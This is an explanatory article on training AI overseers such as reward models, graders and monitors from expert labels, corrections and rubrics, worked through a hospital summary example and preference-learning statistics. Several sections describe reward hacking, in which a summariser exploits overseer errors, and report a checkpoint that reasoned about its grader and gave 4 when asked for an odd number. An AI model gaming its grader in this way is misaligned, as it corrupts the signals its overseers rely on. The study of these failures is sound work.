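# Training AI Overseers from Expert Demonstrations, Corrections and Preference Labels

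## What an AI overseer learns from an expert

An AI overseer is a system that judges the outputs or actions of another AI system. It may give a score, accept or reject the work, or choose the better of two outputs. Developers build overseers because AI models produce far more text, code and actions than people have time to review. They usually train them on the judgements of experts, such as doctors, programmers or editors, so that the overseer can judge work in the experts' place.

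The idea of training a program to learn from an expert is older than language models. In the 1980s, researchers wrote "learning apprentices", programs that acquired rules by observing an expert at work. It was unclear then, and still is, what the machine learns from the expert. An AI overseer might learn the expert's reasons, or it might reach the same verdicts in some other way, and its rate of agreement with the expert can be the same in both cases.

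### Where developers use overseers

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "grader" for overseers at every stage of a model's life: reward models in training, evaluation graders in testing and monitors in deployment.

A reward model scores another model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the model being trained produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes reward models as the predominant mechanism for aligning language models with what users want. It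 says they are based on millions of human judgements and acknowledges that they "can learn behaviors we do not fully understand". Some newer overseers, called generative reward models, write out an assessment before giving a verdict.

Testing works in much the same way, except that the scores go into a results table. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check AI answers to health questions against medical criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

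Netflix generates short explanations of why it recommends a title, and during its experiments it generated hundreds of thousands of them a week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer that checks every explanation before a viewer sees it. When the overseer rejects one, the system adds the overseer's reason to the instructions for the next draft. After three failed retries, the system drops the explanation.

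### One case, five kinds of teaching

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to condense each patient's record into a one-page summary for the next clinician, and a doctor reviews the summaries. One patient's record lists metoprolol, a common heart drug, but gives no dose anywhere. Summary A reads smoothly and contains "metoprolol 50 mg twice daily". Summary B is shorter and clumsier, and contains "metoprolol, dose not recorded". Fifty milligrams twice a day is an ordinary prescription, so a reader would have to check the record to see that anything is wrong with summary A. The doctor rejects A and prefers B.

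This invented example illustrates a real type of error. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most errors in its summaries were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, and few were complete fabrications. One summary gave a patient's weight as 93 kg when the record held a different figure.

The doctor could teach an overseer from this case in several ways.

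| Kind of teaching | What the doctor produces |
|---|---|
| Preference label: a record of which of two outputs she judged better, with no reason attached | B over A. |
| Demonstration: a complete example of her doing the task | "Checked each medicine against the medication list, the discharge letter and the nursing notes. Metoprolol is on the list without a dose, and I can't find one in the other two. Summary A has 50 mg twice daily. Reject." |
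| Correction: her change to something the learner produced | The overseer accepted A and commented "clear and complete". She changes the verdict to "reject" and the comment to "dose not in record". |
| Rationale: a written explanation of a verdict | "I rejected A because its metoprolol dose has no source in the record, and the next clinician may prescribe from it." |
| Rubric: a list of explicit criteria that a reviewer can check separately | "Every dose in the summary matches a dose in the record. Where the record has no dose, the summary notes the gap. Every current medicine appears." |

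Because the task is reviewing, a demonstration is a worked review rather than a well-written summary. Unlike the other entries, it shows where the doctor looked, but a learner might also copy habits that don't matter, such as the order in which she opened the documents. A correction addresses the exact point where the overseer went wrong. But if the doctor only flips the verdict, the overseer gets no more explanation than it would from a preference label.

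A rationale identifies a consideration that matters in one case but leaves open where else it applies. The doctor's point about doses may or may not extend to allergies or laboratory results. A rubric sets the scope in advance, and the doctor can easily set it wrongly. Suppose she writes "every statement in the summary must appear in the record". That rule covers the metoprolol dose, but it also rejects a summary that infers diabetes from a list of diabetes drugs and blood-sugar results, an inference she would readily accept. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns of this failure in automated review of clinical notes, where an overseer instructed to treat every claim without an anchor in the source as a fabrication will flag legitimate medical inference as error. The doctor's real standard depends at least partly on which gaps a reader can safely fill, and she may never have had to put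 that into words.

Developers often combine these forms. At Netflix, human raters write a rationale for every "fail" label, and the guidelines that writing experts prepared for the raters also serve as the overseer's first rubric.

### Matching verdicts and sharing reasons

Suppose the hospital trains an overseer on a few thousand of the doctor's preference labels. In these data, invented doses mostly appear in long, smooth summaries with many numbers, because that is how the hospital's current summariser tends to go wrong. The overseer could then reproduce most of the doctor's choices by checking doses against the record, but it could also do so by penalising numbers, penalising length, or rewarding the phrase "not recorded".

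An overseer using any of these criteria could match the doctor's verdicts on new summaries from the same wards and the same summariser. The usual test of an overseer mainly measures this ability, because it counts how often the overseer agrees with the labels on pairs held back from training.

Matching the expert's verdicts is harder on unfamiliar cases. On a children's ward, where doctors often calculate doses from body weight, a good summary may be full of numbers, and an overseer that penalises numbers will reject good work. Højmark and colleagues cite two well-known machine-learning failures of this type. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Even when the patients are the same, an overseer can be asked to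 judge an unfamiliar aspect of the work. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It concludes that developers should validate an overseer against physicians separately for each criterion, since agreement about factual completeness does not guarantee agreement about safety.

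An overseer can reach the same verdicts as the doctor without relying on the same considerations. More agreement is evidence that it relies on them but can't settle the question, since any finite set of cases also fits some other criterion. A more direct test is to change one fact and see whether the overseer's preference changes as the doctor's does. Suppose "50 mg twice daily" is added to the patient's record and both summaries stay the same. The doctor no longer objects to A's dose, and she now probably prefers A, which reads better. An overseer that relies on her consideration should switch too, but one that penalises numbers will still prefer B, since neither summary has changed.

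A stated reason is a consideration that someone gives as the basis for a verdict. An operative reason is one that changed the verdict, whether or not anyone reported it. Both terms apply to the doctor as well as the overseer. She might write "unsupported dose" when she had already turned against the summary because of its irritating layout. A generative reward model might write "unsupported dose" because that phrase appeared in hundreds of the rationales it trained on, while its verdict depends on length. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about models generally, that a model's written reasoning often does not closely match what it then does.

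A verdict can also be based on a different criterion from the one it appears to reflect. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* used an AI judge to score 103 summaries, and the low scores seemed at first to indicate missing clinical information. A manual review of those summaries showed that the judge had marked them down mainly for leaving out the patient's name after the first sentence, an omission few doctors would care about.

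### When the overseer's scores train another model

Training a summariser on the overseer's scores is much riskier than using the overseer only to flag summaries for a second look. If the hospital only flagged summaries, a mistaken criterion would waste some time and let some errors through, roughly in proportion to how often the overseer's judgments differed from the doctor's.

For each record, the summariser writes several versions, the overseer scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. The overseer's score for a summary *y* is *s*(*y*) = *v*(*y*) + *e*(*y*), where *v* is the value the doctor would put on the summary and *e* is the overseer's error. Training raises *s* regardless of whether the gain comes from *v* or *e*. Early on, much of the gain may come from *v*. Once the summariser writes about as well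 as it can, the remaining easy gains are in *e*.

If the overseer penalises numbers, the summariser increasingly leaves out doses, including those the record supports. If the overseer rewards "not recorded", the summariser starts using the phrase for medicines whose doses are in the record. The summariser's scores keep rising, but the overseer's agreement with the doctor on the original labelled pairs stays the same, because those pairs contain no summaries of this new kind. Training produces summaries unlike the ones the doctor labelled, and it favours those that the overseer scores too highly.

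*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that verdict accuracy can reveal little about this danger. The researchers took two openly available models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three standard tests of reward models. They used each as the overseer to train a copy of the same smaller model under the same set-up. The scores the overseer gave rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the copy trained under Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained under RRM-32B collapsed across general tasks, science, coding and instruction-following. The researchers also compared the overseers' written assessments with reference explanations and found that RRM-32B reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons much more often (a later section gives the rates).

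This evidence is suggestive, but the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that bad reasons alone caused the collapse. The reference explanations also came from another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, and the researchers compared only stated reasons. Still, if only verdict accuracy mattered in an overseer, the two runs should have been much more alike.

Mistaken criteria of this kind do appear in reward models trained on human preferences. Sodhi and colleagues searched for written rubrics that would reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, a top-scoring rubric gave high marks to concrete, usable content even if it had "minor inaccuracies". Such a reward model might well prefer summary A, since "50 mg twice daily" is more concrete than "dose not recorded". Another reward model, trained on people's comparisons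 of web pages, preferred a page with a stronger layout and broken buttons. The researchers expect reinforcement learning to exaggerate such preferences, but they did not test this by training a model against these rubrics.

The summariser described so far doesn't need any picture of its overseer, because selection alone can shape its behaviour. Some models, however, do reason about what their grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe a late training checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number, alongside stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4. To measure this tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents and compared how the copies behaved. The two sets of documents gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards and what some other authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers. Across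 checkpoints of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, behaviour depended more and more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. If a summariser could work out in this way that its overseer dislikes numbers, it wouldn't have to discover this by trial and error.

An overseer's wrong reasons can also do damage without any training, when its comments guide a revision. Suppose the hospital's overseer rejects summary A for being too long. The summariser shortens it but leaves the dose unchanged. Kong and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to check their overseer's explanations as well as its verdicts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer about exercise in pregnancy that a clinician and an AI judge both rated incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, but the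 judge criticised the answer for not listing warning signs and conditions that rule out weightlifting. An automatic rewrite based on the judge's comments would have added that list and left out the warning about falling weights.

### When the expert is wrong

All of this treats the doctor's judgment as the standard, but she can be mistaken. Perhaps the metoprolol dose was in a scanned letter from a cardiologist that she never opened. In that case Summary A was right, and an overseer that has learned to check exactly as she does will reject the next correct summary whose evidence is in a scanned letter.

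Doctors also disagree with one another. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1's judgements on HealthBench matched doctors' judgements about as closely as doctors' judgements match each other, so there was no single medical opinion to match. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a study of AI-written clinical summaries, used the majority vote of seven physicians as its standard. A panel of AI judges, working from key facts that clinicians had chosen, was no less reliable than a single physician when measured against that vote. An overseer that perfectly copied one of the seven physicians would also have copied that physician's disagreements with the majority.

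## Learning from pairwise preference labels

Preference labels don't include reasons, so an overseer trained only on them has to infer the doctor's reasons from the pattern of her choices. Whether it can do so depends on how developers turn her choices into scores and which pairs they showed her.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the summariser writes two summaries, *a* and *b*, of one patient's record, and the doctor picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives them the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that she picks *a*:

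P(*a* over *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives the doctor's choices higher probability. The cross-entropy loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave her choice. If the model gave the summary she picked a probability of about 0.88, the loss is 0.13. If it gave about 0.12, the loss is 2.13. The training algorithm reduces the total loss over all pairs. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the loss.

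When developers train the summariser on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result that the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant, where *r* is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, if an output scores 2 points higher than its rival, its probability relative to that rival rises about sevenfold. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different summarisers if the sizes of their score gaps differ.

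*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the deep-learning version of this procedure, with simulated robots and programs playing Atari games as the learners. A person watched two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. As these choices accumulated, the researchers kept refitting the reward model to them, while the learner kept training against the current version. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people can make mistakes even on an obvious pair.

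Today the outputs are mostly text, and a person, or often another AI model, compares two whole answers to the same prompt. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

Generative reward models, which write assessments, are a larger change, but many still learn only from the label. In *S2J* (2025), for example, the reward is 1 if the model's verdict matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes assessments that ended in a match more likely, including their reasoning. An assessment earns 1 whether it rejects summary A for its unsupported dose or for being too smooth. *JURIST* (2026), which trains a judge of computer code this way, points out that the method needs no labelled reasoning.

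Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant way to train AI judges in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, and argue that it suits some tasks better than others. When the criterion is obvious, as with a maths answer, the judge mainly has to apply it carefully. When judging which chat reply is more helpful, the verdict often depends on which criterion the judge picks, and a single reward at the end gives no separate feedback on that choice. Many datasets already include a sentence or two from the annotator naming the decisive criterion, but training on the verdict alone ignores it. Judges that Hong and colleagues trained with those sentences did 2 to 9 percentage points better on the subjective categories they tested.

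### An example with support and length

Suppose a summary's score is a weighted sum of two features, how well the record supports it and how long it is. In every training pair, the better summary leads by 1 on both, perhaps because the summariser's careful drafts tend to be longer.

An overseer with weights (2, 0) scores summaries only on support, one with weights (0, 2) only on length, and one with weights (1, 1) on both equally. All three give the better summary a lead of 2 and so a probability of 0.88. The doctor then sees a new pair, in which one summary leads by 1 on support but is shorter by 1.

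| Weights (support, length) | Training pairs: probability of the better summary | New pair: probability of the better-supported summary |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

More pairs of the first kind would not help, however many the doctor labels. The prediction on those pairs depends only on the sum of the two weights, so all three overseers have the same loss. Even (3, −1), which penalizes length, fits equally well.

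Something other than the doctor's evidence has to break the tie. Developers commonly add a small penalty on large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it favours (1, 1) among all the weights that add up to 2. With these weights, the overseer treats a long, poorly supported summary and a short, well-supported one as equally good, although the doctor has never judged such a pair. What a language model learned before seeing the labels can also break the tie, which may help or hurt. This may partly explain a result in *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where strong general-purpose generative models judged legal answers more robustly than existing reward models fine-tuned for judging. The general models may simply be more capable, though.

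*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a robotics example of the problem. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model can reach zero training error by using colour instead of size.

The remedy is to compare outputs on which the features disagree. If the doctor picks the shorter, better-supported summary in the new pair, that one label multiplies the odds of the weights (2, 0) over (0, 2) by about seven, and three such labels multiply them by about 400. Ruling out (1, 1) takes more labels, because each one shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.8. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that looks for features its teaching data have left undecided and chooses its next comparisons to test them. However, the robot starts from a list of candidate features,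 and a developer who has not thought of "contains the phrase 'not recorded'" as a feature will not think to vary it.

Preference labels can also fail to identify a suitable reward even when the pairs cover everything. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a model of choice as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences generated by it contains enough information to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour. The paper proves that the usual model, in which people prefer whichever clip has the higher total reward, can fail this test. One case is a person who never makes an inconsistent choice. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap between two options from how often people pick the weaker one, so a perfectly consistent doctor's choices show which options are better but not by how much.

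Knox and colleagues also doubt that people choose between clips by comparing their total reward. In one of their illustrations, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. An overseer trained on the wrong assumption about what people are comparing will misinterpret even sincere labels.

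### What a set of comparisons determines

Most theory about the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the hidden scores exist and asks how fast the fit approaches them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. For any two outputs that people compared, the data contain a proportion, namely how often they chose *y* over *y′* for the prompt *x*. The collection of these proportions is the conditional preference distribution:

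ω(*y* over *y′* | *x*) = P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) / (P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) + P(*x*, *y′*, *y*))

Here P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) is the share of the data in which *y* won and *y′* lost. This distribution contains all the preference information in the labels. It is undefined for a pair that nobody compared.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores can reproduce the distribution only if the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Suppose doctors choose summary A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Each of those is odds of 4 to 1, so A should beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If doctors choose A over C only 60% of the time, perhaps because they notice different things when those two are side by side, no set of scores can match all three figures.

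Pukdee and colleagues proved that training then finds the closest distribution that scores can produce. They measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weighted each pair by how often people compared it. This fit is called a KL projection. If the doctors compared the three pairs equally often, the best scores give 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. These scores preserve the order, but every percentage is wrong. If the doctors rarely compared A with C, the fit would move towards 80%, 80% and 94%. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

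In a test on synthetic data, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no scores could match it, without changing the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, training on either version came close to those scores, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points for the altered data and 2.8 for the unaltered data.

They also show that the model is appropriate if the winning and losing outputs for a given prompt are drawn independently. Developers break this condition when they edit a rejected output and record the edited version as the winner. The scores may still be useful, but the model is no longer guaranteed to be appropriate.

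With a limited number of labels, accuracy also depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference in score between two outputs. The overseer still ranks the pair correctly if the error in its estimated difference is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the distinctions that matter in use. It is determined by the two scoring functions that disagree least on the training pairs relative to how much they disagree on the test outputs. If two functions agree on every training pair but disagree on the test outputs, connectivity is zero.

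Connectivity is zero in the support-and-length example. When scores are weighted sums of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences in the training pairs, rescaled to the test data. In the example, every entry of the unscaled matrix is 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. One eigenvalue is zero because moving weight from length to support changes no prediction on the training pairs. If the two features are uncorrelated in the test data and each has a variance of 1, connectivity rises to 0.1 when support and length point in opposite directions in 5% of training pairs, and to 1 when they do so in half. The bound on the estimation error in Pukdee and colleagues' theorem is proportional to one over the connectivity, so there is no finite bound when connectivity is zero.

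They tried the idea on four public preference datasets, training a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and testing all four models on answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test data but the smallest margins, reached 78.4%. The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had large margins and low connectivity, and their models reached 74.0% and 74.8%. This fits the theory only loosely, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but did slightly better. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the experiment measures how well one reward model predicts another.

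Developers affect both quantities when they build pairs. A common method is to generate *N* answers and pair the best with either the worst or another chosen at random. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger *N* widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the winners all score near the top. They recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful. If a hospital always paired an excellent summary with a terrible one, it would get clear labels, but its overseer would learn little about choosing between two decent drafts.

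### Length and formatting shortcuts

Length and quality are often correlated in real preference data, so reward models can use length as a shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that reward models can pick up: the number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the rank correlation between score and answer length on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It was 0.37 and 0.27 for two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because longer answers are sometimes better. A correction intended to remove the influence of length instead raised the first model's correlation to 0.44 on this unfamiliar data.

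A more telling test uses only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from a public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. It keeps pairs where the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and at least as heavily formatted. These are real counterparts of the new pair in the table. An overseer that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so an ordinary test is needed as well.

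To discourage long answers, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model against a published reward model. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while holding steady on a multiple-choice test. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the drop in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the reward model relied on several correlated surface features, and that penalizing one of them pushed training towards another.

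They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a repair that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers the newly trained model writes. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a language model for Indian languages using an AI judge that writes out its verdicts. Where the earlier version had answered with a bare phrase, the judge-trained version put the phrase in a full sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some readers might prefer the full sentence, but the paper compared the judge only with labels from other AI models, so it provides no evidence that speakers of those languages prefer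 it.

### Why developers still use labels

Labels are quick to collect. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people typically took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The learner received feedback on less than 1% of what it did. A doctor comparing two summaries takes far longer because she has to read both and check the record. But she would have to do that for any kind of feedback, and recording her preference then takes only a click.

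People can also label work they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. Nobody could easily have demonstrated the backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it was unclear how to write a reward formula for it, but anyone could see which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. A patient could also tell which of two explanations of a diagnosis was clearer without being able to write either.

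Comparisons also avoid some of the problems with scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of outputs both by scoring them and by comparing pairs. Some experts used the extremes of the scoring scale for 10% of items and others for 81%. Their comparisons agreed more closely with the group consensus than their scores did, with each expert's rank correlation with the consensus ranging from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

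Labels may also capture judgements that the expert has never put into words, such as the doctor's sense of which gaps a reader can safely fill. If her choices follow a consistent standard, her labels on enough well-chosen pairs will contain some evidence of it. The labels don't depend on her ability to explain her choices, which matters because people sometimes defend choices they did not make. If developers want the standard in words, they can try to infer written criteria from the labels.

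### How far experts agree

Learning from preference labels assumes that the people choosing apply a reasonably stable standard. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on such labels. That ceiling is too low, because if the experts split two to one on the remaining pairs, a model that always sided with the majority would match about 86% of the individual labels.

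Some of the inconsistency comes from people changing their own answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their preference strong and 58.6% when they had called it slight. The sample is small. Participants were also judging which answer they would like to receive, so doctors checking doses would probably be more consistent. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

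Experts with a shared rubric can agree well. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored answers to clinical cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of their averaged scores ranged from 0.75 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. The standard conversion gives a reliability of roughly 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert's scores.

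Agreement can also be very poor where mistakes matter most. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages, again with a shared rubric. Reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Part of the disagreement could come from using the rating scale differently, so pairwise comparisons might have reduced it. But interviews suggested a deeper disagreement about priorities. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context.

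The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a division. If two psychiatrists always prefer answer A and the third always prefers B, the pooled labels favour A two times in three, which gives A a lead of 0.69. A single psychiatrist who chose A two times in three would produce the same lead. An overseer trained on the pooled labels learns that A is slightly better, though none of the three psychiatrists holds that view.

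## Learning from examples of expert judgement

Labels pooled from several experts can reflect a standard that none of them holds. Developers can instead collect many judgements from one expert and model how she makes them. Psychologists did this decades before anyone trained a reward model, by fitting simple formulas to experts' scores. Developers can now also train a language model on an expert's written reviews. Robotics researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an expert's goals from her actions.

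### Fitting a formula to an expert's scores

Suppose the doctor scores 200 summaries from 0 to 10. For each summary, a developer records a few measurable facts, which psychologists call cues: the number of unsupported doses, the number of missing medicines and the length. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best predict the doctor's scores:

predicted score = *a* + *b*₁ × (unsupported doses) + *b*₂ × (missing medicines) + *b*₃ × (length)

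The developer can now use the formula in the doctor's place, a method called judgemental bootstrapping. The calculation uses only the doctor's scores, not information about which summaries later misled a clinician.

In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) traces the idea to American corn judges, who rated ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. In a 1917 study, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. The formula followed the ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It also showed that the judges put too much weight on the length of the ear.

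Armstrong advises developers to include cues that experts may not realise they are using. An interviewer may believe she is judging only job skills when she is also responding to a candidate's height or accent. He suggests using more than 100 real cases, or at least 20 invented ones in which the cues vary independently. Like comparisons in which the better-supported option is shorter, invented cases help separate the effect of one cue from another.

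### The lens model

The usual framework for studying these formulas comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, people often can't observe the thing they are judging, such as tomorrow's weather or the severity of a disease, so they infer it from cues, which act like a lens between the person and the object. In an early application from 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

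To analyse such a study, researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the expert's judgements. The lens model equation then breaks the expert's accuracy into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

- *r*ₐ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the truth.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues.
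- *R*ₛ is the expert's consistency, the correlation between her judgements and the formula fitted to them.
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the expert weights the cues in roughly the right proportions.
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of her judgements that the formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when she picks up something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that nobody recorded.

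The formula fitted to the expert has an accuracy of *G* *R*ₑ. It therefore beats her when

*G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

The left side is the accuracy she loses by departing from her own weights, and the right side is the accuracy she gains from insight that the formula doesn't capture. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for *R*ₛ, because an expert who reliably follows a complicated rule will also have a low *R*ₛ. If that rule works, the benefit appears in *C*.

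### How the formula can beat the expert

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check both the psychologists' ratings and the formulas fitted to them against the diagnoses.

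The psychologists' accuracy averaged 0.28, and their formulas' averaged 0.31. The average *G* was 0.68 and the average *R*ₑ was 0.46, which multiply to the formulas' 0.31. For the psychologists, an average *R*ₛ of 0.77 reduced this to 0.24. Their average *C* of 0.08 added back about 0.05, which wasn't enough to match the formulas.

Goldberg attributed the lost accuracy mainly to random error. Clinicians get tired, bored or distracted, and they may rate the same profile differently on different days. Regression averages out much of this variation and keeps the clinician's general tendency, and the resulting formula always gives the same profile the same rating.

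The formula was more accurate than its psychologist in 86% of cases. This comparison used the same patients for fitting and testing, which favours the formula. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 79% of cases. When he fitted them to a tenth of the patients, they were more accurate in 72% of cases.

Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. The average of all 29 had an accuracy of 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average had an accuracy of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to correct. An overseer trained on the consensus of several doctors would probably gain less from the removal of random error than one trained on a single doctor's scores. The main advantage of the overseer trained on the consensus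 would be lower cost, since the doctors wouldn't all have to read every new summary.

Later reviews generally find the formulas more accurate. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers and found a mean accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. The figure for formulas is probably somewhat too high, because the review did not test them on new cases. In Armstrong's review of 11 comparisons with unaided experts, the formulas were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two.

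It is less clear whether expertise protects a person from being outperformed by a formula modelled on their judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the formula's advantage shrank when judges had more experience, and when they had to work out the values of the cues for themselves. The average *C* was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which suggests that experts use something the formulas leave out. However, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found no clear evidence that the formulas' success depended on expertise. The review excluded studies in which people received feedback as they went along, because professionals rarely get it. Some individual results strongly favoured the experts. In one study of IQ estimates from inkblot tests, the formulas' accuracy was 0.14 to 0.17 below that of the clinicians they were modelling.

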